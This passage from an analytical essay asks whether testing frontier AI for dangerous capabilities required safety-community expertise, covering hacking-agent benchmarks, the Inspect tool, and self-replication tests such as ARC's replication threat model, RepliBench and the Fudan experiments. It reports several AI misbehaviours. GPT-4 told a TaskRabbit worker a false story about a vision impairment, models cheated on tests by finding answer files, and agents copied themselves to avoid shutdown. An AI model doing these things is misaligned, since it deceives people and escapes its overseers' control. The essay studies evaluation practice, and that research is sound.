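For the more intuitive or creative elements, the institute settled on norms it expects to change and set up a working group to coordinate the effort. This resembles one way Collins says a difficult technique becomes routine, in which people who work together spread it among themselves although none of them can state it. In a later book, reviewed by Taber (2013), Collins argued that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to individuals. If elicitation is like that, a government gains more from keeping a team of ordinary ability together for a year than from hiring one gifted prompter.

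Before it receives a model, the UK AI Security Institute writes, reviews and approves its experiments, including a draft of the report, and prepares guidelines for elicitation. It leaves the final prompts, the arrangement of tools and the sampling settings open until staff have the model. Experience would be most useful for making these choices, because the deadline is close by then.

These parts may still be possible to write down. The institute's complaint that methods transfer poorly between models and tasks suggests that the difficulty is that the right answers keep changing. Someone could have written a manual on how to prompt GPT-4, but it would soon have been out of date, and so would a veteran's tricks. The veteran's remaining advantage is mainly a habit of suspecting the set-up before blaming the model.

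Experiments can also settle some questions that testers used to answer by feel. *The Elicitation Game*, another study of models with deliberately hidden abilities, compared several techniques for recovering those abilities. It reports that on multiple-choice questions, prompting worked but steering (altering the model's internal activity as it runs) did not. A tester who has read this no longer needs intuition to decide which of the two to try first on such questions.

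By July 2026, written advice had become much more detailed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the British and American institutes, addressed its guide to outside evaluators, including ones who have yet to start. Much of the guide covers things a beginner would not think to ask about. Two companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities because one has compressed it or limits how much text it can take in, so the guide advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and look into any large discrepancy. A model's answers can vary even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Models also cheat, by searching for the answers online or finding a solution file that someone left on the test machine. Collins called this kind of tacit knowledge mismatched salience.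 The expert does not realise that the beginner needs telling, and the beginner does not know what to ask, so the knowledge is tacit only until someone writes it down.

The guide also says that evaluators may have a language model improve the prompts rather than do it by hand. But three years after governments began testing, this official manual gave the most detail on the simplest kind of test. The network limited the guide to existing automated tests. It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, and for tests of agents it refers readers to other sources, including METR's protocol.

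### Putting the skill into software

When biologists first used PCR, the reaction that copies DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Today, Dennis notes, laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. In AI testing, the closest equivalent is Inspect, open-source software that the British institute released in May 2024. It provides agent scaffolds, prompt management tools, automatic grading and detailed logs, so new teams don't have to build these themselves. A companion collection has grown to more than 200 ready-made tests.

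Established testers also adopted Inspect. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research gave up its own testing software after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. It had earlier offered a common format for tasks, so that one organisation could run tasks another had written.

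J.J. Allaire, who created Inspect, came from outside the safety community. He founded RStudio, a company that makes tools for data scientists, and wrote Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute (Husain, 2025, *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*). Some of the most useful know-how was evidently how to make software that researchers want to use. But Allaire had colleagues at the institute who tested frontier models, and he presumably learned from them what the software had to do.

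The playbook, which the institute released after about two years of building its systems, covers the infrastructure needed to run the tests. Testers need somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit their calls to each developer's model, and computers large enough to host their own models. The institute describes much of this work as invisible and rarely documented, and says that every serious team had been developing it from scratch. Having to do so was probably one of the larger obstacles for a newcomer in 2023. But the knowledge could plainly be written down, even though nobody had yet done it, and people who run large computer systems for a living would have had most of it.

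Software takes over less of the judgement. Inspect runs a bad prompt just as it runs a good one, and it makes it easier to produce results that look complete. As with PCR, someone still has to know whether the results make sense.

### Courses and job advertisements

Apollo's starter guide gave beginners a reading list and some encouragement in January 2024, and organised teaching developed alongside such guides. Two of the main routes into alignment research are ARENA, a bootcamp of a few weeks for engineers, and MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors for a few months. Both attract people who already want to work on AI safety, so they are a poor test of how quickly an engineer with no particular interest in safety would learn. Outside those programmes, Allaire gave a guest lecture on the main government testing tool in Husain's 2025 course on evaluating language models. One lecture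 is not enough to teach students to test frontier models, but it shows that a working engineer could by then learn about the tool without joining the safety community.

Employers' requirements suggest how much they expected people to learn on the job. The UK AI Security Institute says on its *Careers* page that substantial experience of machine learning, especially with language models, is helpful for most technical roles, but that some of its most valuable hires will instead have other expertise, such as cybersecurity. Applicants can expect a technical interview and a take-home coding test. The institute does not list earlier work on alignment among the things it looks for, and Apollo is similarly open to people from industry.

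These statements describe whom an employer would consider, and the people it hires may be different. An organisation that already has experienced testers can also hire people without experience, because it can pair them with someone who knows the work. The same advertisement would mean less from a new institute without such staff.

### Whose product was the teaching?

Much of the evidence that outsiders could learn elicitation is material that the safety community wrote at METR, at Apollo and partly at the British institute. An engineer who learned the job quickly in 2025 by reading METR's rules and running tests in Inspect would have owed some of that speed to the safety community. The British taskforce's staff had none of this material when they started work in 2023.

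This is a serious objection to using the later manuals as evidence about 2023, but it does not show that no one else could have written them. METR's founders had no manual either. Dennis points out that the Manhattan Project's physicists did not begin with tacit knowledge of bomb-building. They acquired it on the job, drawing on what they already knew from experimental physics and chemistry. The equivalent background for elicitation is experience with language models, software engineering and careful experiments, which people in many companies and universities had. In 2023 they lacked a reason to apply it to dangerous capabilities, whereas the safety community had one and acted on it first.

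Much of the content also came from outside the safety community. The British institute describes keeping practice tasks apart from test tasks as standard in machine learning. The international guide builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency. When the institute released Inspect, its chair, Ian Hogarth, named open-source language-model projects such as GPT-NeoX, OLMo and Pythia as the inspiration, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. The safety community's contribution was narrower and more original: the rules for sorting failures, the idea of a margin for future improvement, and a long list of ways models had misled their testers.

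Without the recruits, a similar manual would probably have appeared later, and the first government tests would have gone ahead with less guidance. The delay might have been only months, because it is easy to try things on a model and much of the background knowledge was common. The sapphire measurements suggest that a few weeks beside an experienced tester could have shortened it further, so a government could have borrowed a specialist instead of staffing an institute with them. Livermore is a reason for caution, because it shows that able people with all the documents can still fail at first, and a government may not notice that it is failing at testing.

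METR proposed testing this by having a second team try to beat the first team's score once the first team has declared that it knows of no easy improvement. Outsiders have since done something close to this on public hacking tests, including in a five-week project on a benchmark called InterCode. Their results are better evidence about whether the know-how could be taught than any syllabus is.

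## How quickly did people outside the safety community match the specialists?

Between 2023 and 2025, several teams tried to get better results on published tests that models had done badly on. The teams included a company's security researchers, university groups, a startup and a safety nonprofit. A few recorded how many weeks or hours they spent, which is the closest thing to a measure of how long the work took to learn. But not all the teams were outsiders, and skill did not account for all of the improvement.

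### Project Zero and Meta's tests

In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) presented security tests they had built at Meta. Some of these measure whether a model can exploit a flaw in a short program. Most of the programs are randomly generated so that models can't rely on memorised solutions. In the buffer overflow tests, the model must supply an input too long for the memory the program has reserved, so that the excess overwrites a neighbouring value. GPT-4 Turbo had the best score, 0.05 out of 1. On a harder set of memory flaws, the best score was 0.24. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models were not yet likely to disrupt attack or defence in this area.

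Glazunov and Brand (2024), members of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, thought the tests made the task unrealistically hard. They pointed out that the model received a whole source file and had to reply with only the answer, without writing down any reasoning or trying anything out. With their own agent, Naptime, they raised the two scores to 1.00 and 0.76.

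They built Naptime on five principles:

- The model should have room to reason at length.
- It should be able to run the program, see what happens and correct a near miss.
- It should have the specialised tools a human researcher would use, such as a debugger and a Python interpreter.
- Software should check every proposed solution automatically and with certainty.
- The model should explore different hypotheses in separate attempts, because it handled several in one attempt very inefficiently.

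Glazunov and Brand drew these principles from how people look for vulnerabilities and from published research on language models. None of the principles depends on having worked on catastrophic risk. METR's team had a very different background but ended up with much the same ideas. Its scaffolds from the same period also gave the model tools, aids to reasoning and a choice among several actions.

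The gain on the buffer overflows is convincing. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 in 20 attempts with Meta's prompt and 0.71 in a single attempt with Naptime. The gain on the harder tests is less impressive. Glazunov and Brand discovered that a number of the programs had a much easier, unintended solution. After they removed it, in 20 attempts GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 with Meta's prompt and the same crash-detection tool. In a single attempt the scores were 0.32 and 0.26, so Naptime helped little on these tests unless the model had more than one attempt.

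Despite their expertise, Glazunov and Brand at first followed Meta's prompt, which lacked a simple instruction that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. When they read the transcripts, they saw that the omission was holding the smaller models back. Adding one instruction raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the buffer overflows from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

It is hard to say how long all this took to learn. The team had worked on Naptime since mid-2023 and published its results in June 2024, two months after Meta's paper. A similar team would probably have needed much less than a year for the tests alone, because Naptime was designed for large, real programs and its tool for browsing code was more than the benchmark needed. The two researchers also worked with colleagues at Google DeepMind, so they may have had help from people who knew the models well.

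Meta had security expertise, and Bhatt and colleagues thanked the company's product security and offensive security groups for their help. But they ran the models with default settings and wanted to demonstrate the tests rather than survey the field. They published a score that was 20 times too low, mainly because they had not set out to find the highest one. A government that relied on such a figure could have been badly misled. Another group of security researchers, who had a different idea of a fair test, corrected the score.

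### Five weeks on InterCode

The other well-known case began at Princeton's computer science department with *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), a framework in which a model writes code, runs it and corrects its mistakes. It included 100 capture-the-flag challenges from picoCTF, a practice site at high-school level. GPT-4 solved 40 of them, according to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026).

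In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 tasks, or 29%. In September, Abramovich and colleagues solved 72 of 100 with EnIGMA, an agent with special tools for operating interactive programs. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) then reported solving 81 of 85, or 95%, with methods it described as simple and well known. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) later reported that this work had taken five weeks.

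Turtayev and colleagues worked at Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, though people sometimes cite their result as a case of newcomers overtaking a leading laboratory. According to its profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, Palisade studies dangerous AI capabilities and how they will affect the risk of catastrophe. It has also appealed for donations from people who care about reducing that risk. The 29% came from a DeepMind study of dangerous capabilities, so working at a laboratory and testing its own model did not guarantee a high score.

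Palisade's work is still informative, because most of it was ordinary engineering. The team started with InterCode's agent, which was limited to ten actions per task, kept only the last five exchanges and cut every output to 500 characters. The team saw in the logs that agents often found the flag but had no turns left to submit it. It gave the agent its full history, longer outputs and more turns, and used an OpenAI feature that makes a model reply in a fixed format. It installed the programs the model had tried to use, then added ReAct and a planning step. A more elaborate method, in which the agent explored several approaches in parallel, did no better.

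The rise from 40% to 95% exaggerates what this engineering achieved. Palisade dropped 15 tasks, mostly because they needed internet resources no longer available. InterCode's agent, using the June 2023 version of GPT-4, solved 40 of the other 85 (47%), and 53 (62%) when it had ten attempts at each task. Palisade's final agent had five attempts and used newer models, GPT-4o to reason and act and o1-preview to plan.

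The comparison is fairer when the model is the same. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks with InterCode's agent and ten attempts. It solved 79 with Palisade's agent and five attempts when it also did the planning. Neither a newer model nor extra attempts can explain the 36 additional tasks. The gain is far larger than the eight points METR got from a year of scaffolding, but METR started with a better agent.

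Turtayev and colleagues also altered the final agent one feature at a time to see which parts mattered.

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o plans instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| No extra packages installed | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| 10 turns per task instead of 30 | 77 |
| No fixed output format | 73 |
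| GPT-4o-mini reasons and acts instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

Changing the model lowered the score the most, followed by removing the fixed output format, which any OpenAI customer could have switched on. The losses of two to four tasks may be partly due to chance. An engineer who had missed any one of the other improvements would still have reported about 90%. But the team never removed ReAct, which it considered its most significant improvement, so the table does not show how an engineer would have done without it.

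An engineer might well have left out ReAct, because Yang and colleagues had tried it in 2023 with mixed results. On other InterCode tasks, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, it raised the success rate for database queries from 47.3% to 58.7%. For operating system commands, which are closer to hacking, it cut the rate from 46.5% to 20.5%. The comparison put ReAct at a disadvantage, since the simpler method let the model continue until the environment confirmed success, whereas a ReAct agent had to decide when to stop. Unfamiliarity with the method does not explain the results, because ReAct's first author, Shunyu Yao, was also an author of InterCode. A tester had to try ReAct on CTFs to learn that it worked there.

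The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. An agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. When Palisade asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks were probably easy. Palisade's best agent solved at least 72 of the other 76 tasks. Asking for flags this way can't detect a model that has memorised how to solve a task but not its flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* raises the related concern that a captured flag does not show how the agent got it.

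InterCode-CTF came out in August 2023, and for about a year nobody published a score above 40%. Part of the later improvement was possible from the start, since the 2023 version of GPT-4 would have solved 13 more tasks with ten attempts. It seems more likely that few people had a reason to try for a better score than that few knew how to get one. Palisade's reason was that it wanted to show earlier studies had underestimated the danger. This supports the view that the safety community contributed motivation more than technique.

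### Two open competitions

Petrov and Volkov next invited other people to compete. In March 2025, Palisade hosted AI entrants alongside human teams at two hacking competitions, with a prize fund of $7,500. The co-organiser of the first was Hack The Box, a company that runs such competitions. According to its report *AI vs Human* (2025), the event lasted 48 hours and had 20 tasks in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A week later, some of the same AI agents entered Hack The Box's annual event, Cyber Apocalypse, which had 62 tasks of more varied kinds.

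| Agent | Who built or ran it | Reported hours | First event, of 20 | Cyber Apocalypse, of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Security startup | About 500 | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | One individual | 17 | 19 | – |
| FCT | Frontier laboratory | – | 19 | – |
| Cyagent | Researchers | – | 18 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual entry | – | 14 | – |
| Claude Code | Palisade | – | 19 | 5 |
| ReAct with planning | Palisade | – | 14 | 2 |
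| Aider | Palisade | – | – | 3 |

The most striking figure, 17 hours, is weak evidence about outsiders. James Lucassen created Imperturbable, and Petrov and Volkov list him only as an individual, without describing his earlier work. He may have had years of experience with models, or none. He also started from existing software, combining EnIGMA with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. He spent much of his time adjusting prompts to stop the model from guessing flags, make it inspect a task before choosing a strategy, and point it to tools it could use easily.

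FCT can't count as an outsider either. It belonged to a frontier laboratory, possibly Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed in *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) that it had been quietly entering such events throughout 2025. The references for Lucas's conference talk, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*, also include the first event. Whoever entered FCT had a laboratory's knowledge of its own models, and may have worked on safety there. Cyagent's members came from a group that Petrov and Volkov had approached for its published work on hacking agents, but how many hours they spent is unknown.

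That leaves CAI as the clearest case. Its builders worked at a startup specialising in AI for offensive security, and they matched or beat every other entrant, including the safety nonprofit that set up the contest. Five hundred hours is about three months of full-time work for one person, or under two weeks for each of the seven people Petrov and Volkov name. These hours cover the agent's design but not what the team already knew about hacking, which was probably a great deal.

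The first event can't show whether the extra hours made a difference, because too many agents scored near the maximum to distinguish the good from the excellent. Petrov and Volkov had chosen tasks that they expected agents to solve about half the time, but four of the seven agents solved all but one. The tasks were also easier to set up than most, because an agent could do all of them on its own machine.

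Palisade entered two agents in that event. The one based on ReAct and planning, descended from the agent that had scored 95% on InterCode, solved 14 tasks. Claude Code, which the team had only prompted for CTFs, solved 19. Within about three months, a laboratory's programming tool, which a newcomer could also have bought, had overtaken the nonprofit's own scaffold.

In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 20 of the 62 tasks and finished ahead of about 90% of all teams, while Palisade's best agent solved 5. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two-thirds of the tasks required connecting to another machine over a network, which their software could not do. A few days of engineering might have fixed this, since it was a software limitation rather than a subtle misjudgement about models. But roughly 20 tasks needed no such connection, and Palisade still solved only 5, so the network problem may not account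 for the whole difference.

Only two teams entered the AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, so the result is weak evidence about who is better. It does show that an outside team could do much better than experienced safety researchers on a new set of tasks under a time limit. It also suggests that the longer effort helped once the tasks became harder and more varied, although the startup's hacking experience may have mattered as much.

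Hobbyists later learned the skill too. In sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* (2026), a competition organiser described a widespread view among players that nobody could place well in a major qualifying round without letting models do some of the solving. The models were much better by then, so this is weak evidence of the players' skill at getting results out of them.

### Agents from universities

In some parts of the work, academics were ahead of the specialists. *ReAct* appeared in October 2022, about a year before the British institute existed. Yao and his co-authors called the prompts straightforward to design, because a person demonstrating a task only has to type his thoughts alongside his actions. METR tested a version of the method, Palisade built its best agent on it, and the British institute used it for the CTFs described at the beginning.

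Researchers at Princeton later did for software engineering what METR was doing for its own tasks. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) wanted models to fix bugs in real programs, and thought that the tools people use might not suit a language model. They read transcripts from a small set of practice problems, noted where the agent had trouble, and redesigned its commands. For instance, they found that a search tool modelled on a normal text editor was worse than none, because the agent opened every result. They also made the editor reject changes that broke the program's syntax.

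With these tools, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the 2,294 problems in the benchmark SWE-bench. The previous best was 3.8%, from a system that could not run anything. On a subset of 300 problems, the same model solved 18% with the new tools and 11% with an ordinary command line. The Princeton team achieved this considerable gain from scaffolding alone by reading transcripts and trying alternatives, as METR and the British institute did. METR found that open-source agents did worse than its own basic one, but this evidently did not apply to everything outsiders built.

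Some of what the Princeton team learned in 2024 about helping a model use its tools seems to have soon become less necessary. The team's later *mini-swe-agent* has a core of only about 100 lines of Python and scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the problems. That score can't be compared directly with the 12.47%, because it comes from much newer models on different problems.

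Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois got a dramatic hacking result with the least work. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), they collected 15 real security flaws that were already public. Their agent was 91 lines of code and used the ReAct implementation in LangChain, the library that had worked so badly for METR. Given a description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 87% of them within five attempts and succeeded in 40% of single attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited only 7% within five attempts.

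The count of 91 lines understates the work of building the agent because it leaves out the prompt, which was 1,056 tokens long and told the agent to be creative, try different approaches and not give up. Fang and colleagues thought the prompt was probably also the main reason DeepMind's hacking agent seemed to do so much worse than theirs, but they could not be sure because DeepMind had not released the details. At OpenAI's request, Fang and colleagues withheld their own prompt from the public and offered it only to people who asked. The most valuable part of the agent was therefore written down but not freely available to a newcomer in 2024. This secrecy was an obstacle to learning, but a government could probably have got round it by asking.

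Academics at Stanford built the test as well as the agent. For *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues selected 40 tasks from four professional hacking competitions and measured each one's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it. They divided each task into steps to see how far an agent got. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks without help, and no model solved one that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. The models rarely refused, since the prompt told them that they were security experts taking part in a challenge to assess vulnerabilities.

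Like any first score, the 17.5% may be too low. The communities also overlap more here than they seem to. Open Philanthropy, which had called in 2023 for harder tests of agents, funded Cybench and part of the Illinois study. The researchers were academics who were clearly able to do the work, but money from a grant-maker concerned about AI risk may be partly why they studied these subjects when they did.

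### What the newcomers did not have to do

In all these cases, people who could already program well got good results within weeks or months, and sometimes faster when they started from an existing agent. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusive reading of "required", that nobody outside the community could have learned to elicit a model's abilities. Project Zero and CAI are the best evidence against that reading. The Princeton work is nearly as good, though it mostly concerned ordinary programming. Palisade's five weeks show how little time the engineering took, but not how long people from another background would have needed.

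The published cases probably make learning look faster than it was, because teams that spend five weeks on a benchmark and gain nothing rarely write a paper about it. Petrov and Volkov invited nine security startups to their first event and none accepted, while CAI volunteered. The sample is therefore mostly people who expected to do well.

Public benchmarks also come with much of the preparation already done. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) describes what InterCode provides, including a sealed environment for each challenge, code to start and reset it, and an automatic check of the flag. The user only has to connect a model and improve the agent. In a government's test, someone must first build the tasks, make sure they can be solved, and decide what counts as success. The unintended solution in Meta's programs and the 15 tasks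 that Palisade had to drop show that even competent people can easily get this wrong.

Earlier scores gave the newcomers another advantage. Palisade knew that EnIGMA had reached 72%, and Project Zero knew that every program contained a hidden flaw. Like the builders who knew that the laser could work, they had good reason to keep trying after a failure. The first people to test an unreleased model have no earlier score to aim for.

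Government testing also allowed less time. Five weeks is longer than the one to two weeks the British institute planned for its lightest tests, and longer than METR had with o1-preview, so newcomers would have had to practise on older models before the new one arrived. In 2023 they could have practised with ReAct and, from August, with InterCode, but not with EnIGMA, Claude Code or Inspect. A good team that began that summer could plausibly have been ready to run hacking tests by the end of the year, but it would still have needed someone to decide which other abilities were worth testing.

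## Did deciding what to test for autonomy need safety-community expertise?

The hacking benchmarks came with their tasks already chosen. A government that began testing in 2023 first had to decide whether to look for hacking skill, help with weapons, fraud, or some harm that no machine had ever done. Choosing what to test takes a different skill from running the test. The choice was hardest for autonomy evaluations, because there were no past cases to learn from. If the safety community had expertise that others lacked, it is most likely to show up in deciding what to test for autonomy.

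### From a takeover story to twelve tasks

METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. On its early home page, ARC Evals said it expected AI systems to become able to do most of what people do, including starting businesses and finding security flaws. It thought it very plausible that some would pursue goals at odds with a thriving civilisation, either because someone wanted chaos or because efforts to make them safe had failed. If such systems could also copy themselves and resist being shut down, it would be hard to put an upper limit on the damage. The team therefore tested for "autonomous replication", an AI's ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, included the ability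 to adapt to unfamiliar challenges and called the combination autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA).

Barnes gave three reasons for testing whether a model could copy itself, even though a model could do a great deal of harm without doing so. In June 2023, in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, she argued that the damage from most technologies is limited because a person has to decide to use them, whereas an agent that seeks power by itself has no such limit. She later told Filan that replication may not be where most of the risk lies, but that it would probably come early, because an AI that can gather servers and money is dangerous at a lower level of ability than one that its owner can switch off. She also said that testing stops giving much assurance once a model can replicate. A model with billions of dollars and many copies of itself could put more work into drawing out its own abilities than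 any tester had, so an earlier finding that it could not design a weapon would no longer mean much.

The team based its tasks on the hardest steps on the easiest path to an AI takeover, such as taking a credit card and setting up a server that runs a copy of the model. Its threshold for danger was whether the model could plausibly replicate "assuming no human resistance". The team did not ask whether anyone would notice the copies, or whether the copies could earn enough to keep running in competition with other AIs.

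Little of this reasoning depends on knowing how language models work. A fraud investigator could have followed it, and would have known more about stolen cards and rented servers. But it starts from the idea that software might act against the people who made it, and in 2022 few people outside the safety community would have spent a year working on that. Filan suggested to Barnes that people worried about AI may have useful ideas partly because they are ideologues and look into things that others ignore. Barnes was less sure, and said that such people were far from the only ones doing good machine-learning science.

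OpenAI approached her team as part of its wider programme of outside testing for GPT-4. In a now-famous episode, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and turned to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal itself and claimed to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that a researcher had suggested and facilitated the steps that brought in the worker. The team concluded that GPT-4 could not replicate, because it made things up and its complex plans often went off course. In Barnes's example of a phishing scam, GPT-4 knew what the scam involved but took the steps in the wrong order, and had not built the website that its email was supposed to link to.

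Kinniment and colleagues then gave four agents 12 tasks. Some were errands almost any agent would need to do, such as finding a figure on Wikipedia. Others matched parts of the replication story. Creating a Bitcoin wallet and stealing a student's login by phishing are ways to get resources. Installing a language model on a rented server is close to copying oneself, and setting the agent to restart whenever its machine does is a way to survive. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues did not treat this as assurance about the next generation of models.

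Thomas Broadley soon showed that a programmer could repeat much of this. He later joined ARC Evals, but had been a software developer for four and a half years before that. For *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, he wrote his own GPT-4 agent and ran it on his laptop. It completed five of the 12 tasks, including all those ARC's agents had completed and the Bitcoin wallet task, which they had not. One of ARC's agents got further at installing a language model, however. Broadley spent two or three hours on the prompt. In a later talk, *The world if we measure AI catastrophic risk*, he said the work had taken a week and that he thought many experienced developers could do the same.

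Some of his set-up made the job easier. He could edit the agent's commands before they ran, he reworded one task after the agent refused to look for a password, and he did not attempt the last three tasks because he expected the agent to fail. He also warned that quick one-off tests are easy but reproducible ones are hard. Still, a week's work by a web developer matched most of what the specialists had published. But he did not have to come up with the 12 tasks or decide that they were the right ones.

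### Splitting replication into parts

Others quickly adopted the idea. According to Broadley's talk, Anthropic's safety policy made passing an ARA benchmark one of the results that would trigger stricter precautions. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company ran its own replication tests, which included loading an open-source language model onto a rented server. GPT-4o completed some steps but scored 0% over 100 trials.

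A score of zero doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute therefore divided replication into four parts in RepliBench (2025): obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of the developer's computers, installing copies on other machines, and keeping them running there for long periods. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to measure a model's progress on each part, even if it failed at replication as a whole.

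The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. According to the UK AI Security Institute, models were good at navigating hosting companies' websites, renting servers of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at the identity checks that financial firms make on new customers.

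RepliBench counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, as in the institute's CTF experiment. If attempts are independent, a model with a 50% chance of passing by that measure succeeds in only about 7% of single attempts. With one try at each step, it would complete four such steps in a row about once in 50,000 attempts. Real replication would allow retries at some steps, such as installing software, but probably fewer at others, such as convincing a bank. RepliBench therefore gives good evidence of whether a model can do the individual steps, but much weaker evidence of whether it can complete the whole replication.

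The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later gave success rates of 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025 on the institute's self-replication tests. These tests are simplified, so the 60% is not the chance that a model could escape and survive. The models were also following testers' instructions, and the institute had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

Over roughly the same period, the institute found that success on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. A government that had measured only software engineering, without knowing about ARA, would have seen a similar climb. In 2024, Barnes wanted someone to find out whether tests built for different threats measure different abilities, or mostly measure whether a model can "put one foot in front of the other". If they mostly measure the same thing, choosing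 the right threat model helped less with tracking progress than the effort behind it suggests, though it would still have helped show where models get stuck. A software benchmark would not have included the identity check, but someone who had worked in a bank's fraud department might well have thought of it.

### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) that two models could already replicate. They built agents on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in versions with about 70 billion parameters, and asked each agent to produce a live, separate copy of itself. The Llama agent succeeded in 50% of trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. They said they had followed the methodology of the leading developers, whose own tests had found little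 risk. In a March 2025 follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), 11 of 32 systems succeeded, including some with only 14 billion parameters.

Pan and colleagues described their two models as weaker than the leading ones, so differences between the tasks probably explain why their results were so much higher than OpenAI's 0% for GPT-4o. Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of these models, so the agent did not have to steal anything. The researchers provided the machine, so the agent did not have to earn money, rent a server or prove its identity to anyone. It mostly had to copy the right files, start a second copy and fix whatever went wrong. That is real system administration, but it covers only one of RepliBench's four parts well. The team also looked at persistence in some trials, in which agents copied themselves to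 avoid a shutdown or set off a chain of copies.

The March 2025 paper defends the design on the grounds that earlier studies had tested separate subtasks, while this was the first to test replication from beginning to end, with a task that drew on the same range of abilities. This defence has some merit, because a model that can do each part may still fail to combine them. But the agent started with most of what a runaway AI would need to get for itself.

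METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025 and found no significant risk of self-replication, according to *Resource acquisition*, a summary of the evidence on an AI governance website. METR argued that a realistic threat would require too many things to happen at once, since the AI would have to be misaligned and escape oversight as well as find the resources to keep going.

The Fudan researchers could evidently run the test, since they built agents, repeated trials and read the logs. But Pan and colleagues also wrote that AI systems would take over more machines, "form an AI species" and collude against people. A copying exercise on a supplied computer doesn't support that conclusion, and a government that relied on the headline would have overestimated the danger.

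This is some evidence that judging a threat takes more than technical competence. It is weak evidence that only the safety community could make that judgement, because it comes from one team and because ARC's definition of replication, which included acquiring money and servers, was already public. Anyone who compared that definition with the experiment could see what was missing. The copying result was also useful, because it showed that publicly downloadable models could do a step that some people had assumed was still out of reach.

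### Skills the safety community lacked

Some critics think the safety community lacked expertise that other fields had. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had worked on safety-critical systems, argued this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), which first appeared in 2023 when she was at the security company Trail of Bits. Engineers in her field assess a particular system in particular conditions. Regulators of self-driving cars, for example, ask for the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which a company built the car. On this view, a list of what a model can do is not enough for a risk assessment, because it leaves out who will use the model, for what, and with which other safeguards. Khlaaf had earlier written a hazard analysis of code-writing models with people at OpenAI, so at least one AI laboratory had already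 used this kind of expertise.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) also complains that the AI community has been slow to adopt methods long used in nuclear power and passenger aircraft. It adapts one of these methods, STPA, to AI. An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to prevent, then maps who or what controls each part of the system and what information they get back. For each control action, the analyst then asks how omitting it, doing it wrongly or doing it at the wrong moment could lead to a loss. For autonomous replication, the map would include the hosting company, the bank and the police as well as the model. The analyst might ask what happens if the hosting company suspends an account a week late, which is a question about the company's procedures that nobody can answer by testing a model.

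According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), developers' safety frameworks still described no systematic method for identifying dangers, though they mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting. ARC's procedure of picking the easiest path to takeover and its hardest steps was more orderly than a workshop. But it covered the paths the team thought of, whereas a hazard analysis tries to make the analyst go through all of them.

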